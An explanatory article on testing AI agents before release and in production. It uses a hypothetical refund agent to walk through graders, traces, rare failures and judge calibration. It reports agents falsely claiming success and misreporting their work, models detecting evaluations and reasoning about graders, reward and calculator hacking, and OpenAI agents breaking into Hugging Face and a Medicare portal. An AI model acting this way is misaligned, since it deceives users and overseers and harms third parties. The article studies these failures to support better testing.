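# Testing AI agents before release and in production, part by part and as a whole

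## What an agent is made of and what can be tested

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools, keep state and act over several steps. While a language model alone takes in and produces text, an agent can also look up an order, change a record or move money, so its mistakes can affect more than the text it produces. Firms now use agents for work such as customer service, programming and research. Testing agents has become its own practice, with terms drawn partly from software engineering and partly from the benchmarks researchers use to compare models.

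There is no single agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and lists common features instead: some independence in planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a user's goal. For testers, it is more useful to know an agent's parts. The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness working together.

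### One refund request, step by step

A hypothetical shop has a support agent that can find an order, read the refund policy, verify a customer, issue a refund and write a reply. A customer writes that the kettle from order 5521 arrived cracked and asks for her $64 back.

Her message first reaches the harness, which assembles the text that the model will receive: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the message itself, and whatever the agent's memory holds about her from earlier conversations. The model first outputs a request to call the order-lookup tool with the number 5521. That request is only text, since the model has no connection to the shop's database. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text for the next step: one kettle, $64, delivered nine days ago, and the email address on the account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic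 AI* (2026) describes this as a separation of concerns, in which the model reasons and the harness executes tool calls, maintains memory and logs every step.

Next the model requests a search of the refund policy, and the search returns the passage on damaged goods, which allows a full refund within 30 days. The model then requests an identity check. A tool emails a code to the address on the account, and the agent has to wait. Ten minutes later the customer types in the code. The model retains nothing from the first half of the conversation, so the harness has to supply the order, the policy passage, and the pending check again from memory.

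The model then requests a refund of $64 on order 5521. The guardrail, a few lines of ordinary code between the request and the payment system, compares the amount with $100. Because $64 is below that limit, the payment tool runs and a new row appears in the shop's table of refunds. If the customer had wanted $240 back for a coffee machine, the harness would have held the request for a member of staff to approve or reject. Requiring approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, is one of several degrees of human involvement that IMDA describes. After the $64 refund, the model writes the reply "your refund has been issued", the harness sends it, and the run ends.

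The shop could have written the $100 rule into the model's instructions instead. IMDA recommends fixed rules in the surrounding system for higher-risk actions. A coded rule is also easier to test, because it gives the same result every time and a tester can check it with a handful of amounts. The model may not always follow a rule in its instructions, so the tester has to run it many times to learn how often it does.

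*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, expresses the same structure in symbols. It defines a harness *h* as a triple of procedures (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* selects the model's input, *U* acts on the model's response and updates the state, and *T* determines when to stop. The harness starts from the task's initial state and repeats the cycle of *C*, model and *U* until *T* ends the run. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. In the kettle run, *C* assembled the order and the policy passage, *U* ran the lookup, the guardrail and the payment, and *T* closed the run after the reply. A test score therefore applies to the model and harness together. If the shop switches to a newer model, or keeps the model and rewrites the tool descriptions, it has a different agent, and the earlier results are evidence about the one it replaced.

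An agent harness is different from an evaluation harness, which is the program that sets up tests, runs the agent on them and collects the scores. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), an agent harness controls the work while it happens, whereas an evaluation harness measures it from outside. De Macedo also requires an agent harness to include at least one control that does not depend on the model following its instructions. The shop's guardrail meets that condition, but a sentence in the instructions would not, because the model could ignore it.

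### The vocabulary of a test

To turn the kettle request into a test, the shop's engineers write down a starting state, an input and a definition of success. The starting state is a test copy of the database in which order 5521 exists and has not been refunded. The input is the customer's complaint, plus a person or program to play the customer when the agent asks for the code. Success means exactly one refund of $64 on that order, made after a successful identity check, and a reply telling the customer about it. These three parts make up one task, and each attempt by the agent is a trial.

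A trial produces a trace, sometimes called a transcript or a trajectory, which is the full record of the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and the timings. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which here means the contents of the refunds table and the status of the support ticket. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the trial from the trace, the outcome or both. One task can have several graders. Anthropic's worked example also concerns a refund, for a frustrated customer. One grader looks up the ticket and the refund in the database. Another checks that the agent called the tools for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. A model scores the reply for empathy and clarity, and a count enforces a limit of ten turns.

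The last line of the kettle run, "Your refund has been issued," is part of the trace, but the outcome is the refund itself, a row in a table. The model can write that line after the payment tool has returned an error, or without calling the tool.

A false success occurs when an agent fails a task but claims to have completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 4,029 retail conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. The agents failed in 895 of them. In 47% of those failures, the closing message claimed a completed action. In 28%, the agent admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer on, and the rest were ambiguous. A real customer would therefore have left with a false assurance in about one in ten of all the conversations.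 The share of false successes is approximate because Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share also depends heavily on the setting. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the environment, false success made up only 3% of failures.

Newer models have since replaced those in that sample, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but other recent work describes the same gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the claims it catalogues (69.3%) as overstatements of what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding, but the page still requested only 100 at a time. In *Babysitting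 AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about agent failures, 10.3% of the reports concern an agent that misrepresented its own actions. People seldom post about runs that went well, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often runs go wrong.

A grader that looked only at the database would also miss some failures. If the refund agent pays out the $64 before verifying the customer, or never verifies them, the refunds table still looks exactly as it should. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speak with customers by telephone, argues for grading the trace as well, because a final snapshot of the database cannot reveal a forbidden step or a disclosure of protected information along the way. Advani cites work on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which Cao and colleagues found a breach of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes.

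### Stage and level

Tests of agents differ in when they happen and how much of the agent they cover. The design stage runs from the first specification to release. The production stage begins with the first real user or the first real side effect, so an agent that staff try out on the live payment system is already in production, even if no customer has used it.

A component-level test examines one part in isolation, such as a tool, a retrieval step, or a single decision by the model. A system-level test gives the whole agent a complete task. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. Both levels are needed. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that a correct answer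 can mask a fault inside, as when an application answers correctly although its search step fetched irrelevant documents. Component tests can also miss faults, because some failures span the model's decisions and the tools, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes in its survey of 355 papers. For example, the shop's lookup tool might report prices in cents, as its specification demands, while the model reliably requests the right refund when it sees a price in dollars. Each part passes its own test, but the agent requests a $6,400 refund for a $64 kettle.

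Crossing the two distinctions gives four places where the shop can test its refund agent.

| | Component level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| **Design stage** | Submit refunds of $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 to the guardrail. Only $100.01 should go to a person. | Run the whole agent with a simulated customer and the cracked kettle. Check the refunds table, and check that verification came before payment. |
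| **Production stage** | Track how often the live order lookup returns an error or no order, and alert an engineer when the share rises. | Every night, compare each reply that announces a refund with the payment records, and list the replies that have no payment behind them. |

The production tests have no ground truth, or prepared answer, to compare with, which Anthropic lists as one of the weaknesses of production monitoring. The nightly comparison only partly solves this problem, because payment records show that a refund happened but not whether the customer was entitled to it.

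Much of the literature uses the terms "offline" and "online" evaluation instead. In the common usage, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) follows, offline evaluation means unit tests and fixed sets of examples before deployment, while online evaluation means production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. The terms then correspond to the design and production stages. Mohammadi and colleagues also use them this way in their survey, but in one passage they limit "offline" to static, ready-made data and count anything that reacts to the agent, including a live simulation, as "online". By that definition, the test with the simulated customer is an online evaluation, although it belongs to the design stage and involves no real customers. A report that an agent passed an "online evaluation" therefore doesn't establish that real users took part.

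### What differs from ordinary software testing

Much of an agent is ordinary software, for which IMDA still recommends unit and integration tests. These are enough for the guardrail and the lookup tool. The model needs more, because its outputs vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for 60,000 trials in total. With identical settings, the share of tasks solved still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst runs. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting that in theory makes the model always choose the likeliest next piece of text. Trials often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. The experiment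 used open-weight models well below today's best, so the exact spread may not apply to stronger models. But the variation at temperature zero has causes common to how providers run large models, such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. One successful trial of the shop's kettle task therefore proves little, because an agent that fails one time in five will usually pass a single trial.

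An agent can also complete a task correctly in more than one way. The refund agent may read the policy before or after it verifies the customer, and a test that requires one order will fail a sound run. Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls made tests brittle. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task on tau2-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, though an airline might not want that loophole used. A sensible test enforces only the order that the shop's rules require, which here is verification before payment.

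Finally, an agent's actions change the environment for the next trial. After one trial of the kettle task, order 5521 has already been refunded, so the right response in a second trial on the same database is to refuse. Each trial therefore needs a fresh copy of the starting state. Leftover data can also make an agent look better than it is. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials.

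## Why agents need testing both before release and in production

Events and experiments in 2025 and 2026 give a shop reasons to test its refund agent both before release and in production, even if it has little time. They count against testing thoroughly before release and then trusting the result, and against releasing early and learning from what happens to real customers.

### What only testing before release can do

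A test before release can expose a harmful fault before it harms anyone. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. It scrapped the release in September because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

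The two faults are worse together than apart. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was meant to be much better at doing tasks without human help. Users depend most on an agent's own account of its work in such tasks. A refund agent with both faults might refund a second order that the customer never mentioned and leave that payment out of its reply, so the customer would have nothing to report. Because OpenAI never released the model, nobody can check how often it would have misbehaved in live use, or whether the tests exaggerated the danger.

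Testing before release can also reveal a dangerous capability before someone uses it in an attack, and the results can change the terms of the release. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the time OpenAI released the model on September 3, it had concluded that the model met the critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company significantly strengthened its protections for that reason.

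Before release, the tester also controls the starting state. The shop's engineers can restore order 5521 to its original state, send the same complaint about the cracked kettle, and run the old and new versions of the agent on it as often as they like. Because the case stays the same, they can tell whether a fix worked, even though the model's outputs still vary. They can't repeat a case this way in live use, because the first customer already has her refund and the next one has a different problem.

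Finally, the shop can test cases that it would not want to meet for the first time in live use. A simulated fraudster can ask for a refund on someone else's order, or an order note can contain a planted instruction to pay out $5,000. If the agent obeys, no money moves, because the payment system is a test copy. This protection works only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the test runs. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

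### Failures too rare for the test set

Suppose the refund agent refunds the wrong order in 1 run out of 1,000. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 500 test runs, this is 0.999^500, so the shop has about a 61% chance of seeing no wrong refunds before release. After release, 100,000 live runs of the same agent will produce about 100 wrong refunds.

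By the same formula, 500 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 600 wrong refunds in 100,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the shop needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the fault's rate per run. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply this arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, where a failure must occur at a rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

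A fault that appears only once may be missed, because somebody has to notice it and recognise it as a fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 live conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs 1 in 10 million times would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

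Running more trials helps less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the same mix of cases as live use, but many faults occur only in particular circumstances. If the lookup tool returns the wrong order only for customers who have merged two accounts, the agent may fail those customers every time. The shop could repeat the kettle task 3,000 times without testing a customer with merged accounts.

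### Unfamiliar requests and recognisable tests

The shop can only partly predict its customers' circumstances, which change over time. In January it may hear from people who want refunds on gifts that someone else ordered, a case nobody considered when writing the tests in June. Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved from week to week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changing requests could have contributed to this, as could OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions during those periods. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one month was a weak guide to the rate in another, even for the same model.

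Tests also differ from live use in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs, in a fresh context, and asked whether each came from a real user or an evaluation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of ordinary tests as evaluations, and 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning pointed to obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments.

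This result shows that the model can tell the difference when asked. To find out whether it does so without being asked, the researchers also searched its reasoning during the original runs. In a group of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal), the model explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A broader measure, which the researchers call metagaming, counts reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. It appeared in 62% of the scheming tests, 76% of tests for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task) and 29% of runs on SWE-bench, an ordinary coding benchmark, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

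A monitoring model then rated how strongly metagaming had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 for the scheming tests, 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real conversations. Because they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, they are weaker evidence than an experiment that removed the cues and measured any change in behaviour. But they make it unsafe to assume that an agent that behaves well in a test will also behave well with customers. If every simulated customer at the shop is called "Test User", the agent may be checking identities carefully partly because of the name.

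OpenAI acknowledges this limit in a clarification added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI tells readers to weigh the test results together with the findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is in a test.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Realistic test material should reduce both problems, and a company that already has users has plenty of it. Williams and colleagues published a method for using it, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. They sample recent conversations with the model now in service, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and a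 judge model counts the known kinds. The share of responses with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. If the company releases the model, the same judge, with the same instructions, counts misbehaviour in live conversations, and the researchers compare the actual rate with the forecast.

The study covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lies about tool results. The researchers analysed three of the releases in retrospect. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

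A company deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. For disallowed content, there were 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses in the 13 cases concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change. That is a real weakness in a test set of hard prompts, but the main comparison still rests on only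 13 cases.

Predicting the rate itself proved harder. The table gives five of the twenty kinds, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed work that it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
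| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lies about tools (first row), which became three times as common with the new model. It predicted the new rate to within 5%. For what the researchers call calculator hacking (last row), its forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three.

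Overall, the simulation predicted about as well as assuming that the previous model's live rates would not change. The researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* incidents found in *N* live responses, using the formula −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*. A lower score means that the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The simulation scored better than the previous model's live rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of incident, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence for the simulation). The averages seem close because the simulation's large gain on tool lies nearly cancels its large loss on false facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

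Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate a hard forecast to beat in those cases. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8. This is encouraging, but a company learns which rates have changed only after release. The comparison with the challenging prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which scored better for 6 of 9 kinds (*p* = 0.047). The researchers decline to call this a confirmation because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones entirely from before release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

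The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and live environments, and less from using older conversations. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the live system. They have since corrected this, and estimate that a perfect match would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The method did well at making tests hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. The audit would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This retrospective finding concerns one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little idea of how well the audit would find rare ones.

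#### Agents and their tools

Most of these results concern chat, and agents are harder to replay. If the shop replays last month's kettle complaint with a new version of its agent, the real database will already show the order as refunded. Giving the new version access to the live payment tool could pay the customer twice. Williams and colleagues face the same problem with Codex, where a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside services.

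They address this with a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the result each tool call would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and tried to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

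This test measures how real the simulation looks to one judge model, but a simulation can look real and still give the wrong rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the live ones. For a new model, GPT-5.5, they give forecasts for this kind of work but no live rates to compare them with. The method therefore has much less support so far for tool use than for chat.

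A team without users could test its agent on conversations from elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll replayed messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and predicted the rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT to within a factor of about three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages, and few resemble work with tools. A shop about to release its first refund agent can test it on old complaint emails, but those will not show how customers react to the agent's questions.

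### Faults that earlier tests missed

Some faults arise only after release, in the systems that run the model, so tests before release cannot find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

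Testing in production could have found the problem, but Anthropic's own checks were slow to do so. Users began to complain in early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how it distributed requests among servers. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

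A similar episode in spring 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug while trying to make better use of stored context, and on April 16 it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality. All three changes concerned the harness or its settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the API, through which developers call the models directly, was unaffected. The agent had therefore become worse even though the underlying models still worked as before.

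Anthropic admits in its account that staff use and internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction. A drop that small is also hard to distinguish from the chance variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs.

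In an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo's method is useful to testers because a change in the order of an agent's actions can show up in traces from real work even when scores on a fixed test suite look normal. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public build, run broader tests for every change to the instructions, and release changes gradually.

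The most serious of these cases involved an agent that OpenAI had never released. In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the government documents that this account comes from.

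This agent had a real side effect, so it was in production once it reached the portal, whatever OpenAI called the run. Nobody appears to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

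In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" that it had also not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Records of a run help only if someone examines them. A same-day check of the Medicare run, such as an alert when an agent tries to get past a login, might have cut the delay from months to hours.

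### Whether live feedback could be enough

An engineer might argue that the shop should skip the tests before release and learn from live experiments and complaints. Many teams work without a prepared test set. Real customers make requests that test writers fail to imagine, those requests do not look like a test, and 100,000 customers will run into faults that 500 trials miss. The forecasting results also lend this view some support, since the previous model's live rates predicted the new model's about as well as an elaborate simulation did.

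The argument is sound for errors that do little harm, show up quickly and are easy to reverse. Anthropic's change to the default amount of reasoning is a good example. In internal tests, the change had made results only slightly worse on most tasks and responses much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and on April 7 Anthropic restored the old setting. The tests had measured the loss in quality, but Anthropic had to learn from users how much they minded it. Similar questions arise for the refund agent, such as whether customers prefer a short apology or a long one. The shop can send each version to half of its customers for a week, compare the ratings, and keep the better one.

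If a new version sometimes skips the identity check, however, strangers will receive refunds on other people's orders, and they will not complain. The real account holder may notice weeks later, when the money is gone. People complain only when they know something went wrong and mind it, so an agent that pays out too much can earn excellent ratings. Feedback also comes late when the agent wrongly reports success, because a customer who reads "your refund has been issued" has no reason to object until the bank statement arrives.

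Sometimes an agent harms a third party rather than a user. Services Australia had no dealings with OpenAI's agent and learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email. Releasing a new version to a small share of users first would limit how many users a fault could affect, but it would not protect a third party from a single harmful run.

Even when users complain, their reports may not identify the cause. The three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March and fixed the last of the problems on April 20. Its engineers would have had an easier task if they had tested each change before releasing it, both on the public build and in sessions left idle for a while.

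The shop should therefore decide what to test before release more by how much harm a mistake could do than by how easy an experiment is to run. It can choose the wording of replies after release by seeing how customers respond. But it should confirm before release that no refund goes out without a verified identity. It should then keep comparing live refunds with the record of identity checks, because a later change to the harness could break the rule even if the model stays the same.

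## Writing test cases and deciding how to grade them

To turn the requirement "No refund goes out without a verified identity" into a test, the shop's engineers need a customer, an order, a conversation in which the agent could skip the check, and a way to tell afterwards whether it did.

### Collecting and wording tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though many teams put this work off because they think they need hundreds. A small set is enough early in development, when a single change often has a large effect on the agent. A mature agent improves in smaller steps, so it needs more tasks and harder ones. The shop can find its first tasks in the bug tracker, the support inbox and the checks its engineers already make by hand before a release. If a customer with two recent orders complained that the agent refunded the wrong one, an engineer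 can copy both orders into the test database, reuse the customer's message, and write down which order the agent should have refunded.

Anthropic's standard for wording a task is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on a run. "The agent should deal fairly with a late parcel" doesn't meet this standard, because one expert would accept an apology and another would expect the postage back. The engineers can fix the task by giving the agent a policy that refunds postage on parcels more than five days late, making this parcel seven days late, and defining success as one refund of the $6 postage. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a programming task as flawed if most of five competent developers, given the instructions but not the tests, would write code that the tests reject.

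The customer's message can be vague, as real ones often are, but the agent must be able to find out everything the grader will check, from its instructions, from the policy or by asking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on coding tasks and judged five wrong. All five had failed an agent for missing details that the task description left out, such as the permitted values of a field.

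Each task also needs a reference solution, which is a run known to pass every grader. For the refund agent, an engineer can produce one by making the tool calls and writing the reply by hand. The reference solution proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct run. Without it, a score of zero could mean that the agent failed or that the task or its graders are broken. Anthropic finds that when a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken.

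Finally, the test set should include cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic tested web search in its chat product, it included questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If every task at the shop ended in a refund, an agent that always gives refunds would score 100%. Some test cases should therefore involve orders that are 40 days old, refunds that need a person's approval, or customers who only ask whether the kettle is dishwasher-safe.

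### One refund task in full

The cracked kettle from order 5521 looks like this as a finished task.

| Part | Content | Grader or check |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The test clock reads March 12. Order 5521 is a $64 kettle, delivered March 3 and not refunded. The same customer's order 5519 is a $64 toaster. The policy allows a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days. | Code compares the database with this description and stops the trial if they differ. |
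| **Request** | The simulated customer reports the cracked kettle, asks for the money back, and types in the emailed code when the agent asks for it. | A judge model reads the customer's lines. The engineers rerun the trial if the customer left the script. |
| **Required outcome** | One refund of $64 on order 5521, no other refund or change to an order, and a reply that states the amount. | Code checks the database. A judge model checks the reply. |
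| **Permitted variation** | The agent may read the policy before or after the identity check, repeat a lookup, and word the reply as it likes. | No grader scores these choices. Two reference runs that differ in them must both pass. |
| **Forbidden actions** | Requesting a refund before a successful identity check, or requesting one on order 5519, even if the agent later reverses it. | Code searches the trace. Any match fails the trial. |

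Some of these details guard against faults in the test. If the test used a real clock, the order would fall outside the 30-day window three weeks later, and the correct response would change to a refusal. The toaster costs the same as the kettle, so a grader that checked only the amount would miss a refund on the wrong order. The ban on other changes follows *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test environment from Apple for agents that work with tools and images. Its database score drops to zero if the agent changes any table that the task does not mention.

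### Code, judge models and people

Code is the cheapest grader and gives the same result every time it grades the same work. It typically errs because a condition in it doesn't quite match the requirement, and it repeats that error in every trial. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% should not have been counted as failures. Most of these came from graders that rejected acceptable work, and the rest from broken tasks.

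A judge model can assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply explains the refund clearly. It can also be cheap. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that manage cloud servers, a judge model cost six cents and took 15 seconds for three scenarios. A more thorough judge, an agent that set tests for the others and inspected the results, cost 96 cents and took 15 minutes.

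Judge models can give different verdicts on the same input. An audit of benchmark graders in *Veritas* (2026) found that the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and the models are now old, so a current judge should be more consistent on clearer cases.

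A judge model can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reran judge models on the same items in *Reliability without Validity*, and the model with the most stable verdicts also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Taking the majority of repeated judgements reduces chance variation but does not remove this kind of bias.

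Human graders set the standard for the others, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. When three experts labelled the same 100 runs for Ma and colleagues, each pair agreed 89% of the time on average. Anthropic therefore recommends using code wherever possible, judge models where the task needs them, and people mainly to check the judges. It also advises using a separate judge for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information.

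### Calibrating a judge model

Before the shop relies on a judge model, it should compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Ma and colleagues drew 100 runs from five versions of their agent. Three experts labeled them using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts, and the majority decided each label. The table compares those labels with the verdicts of Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

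| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: pass** | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| **People: fail** | 2 | 54 | 56 |

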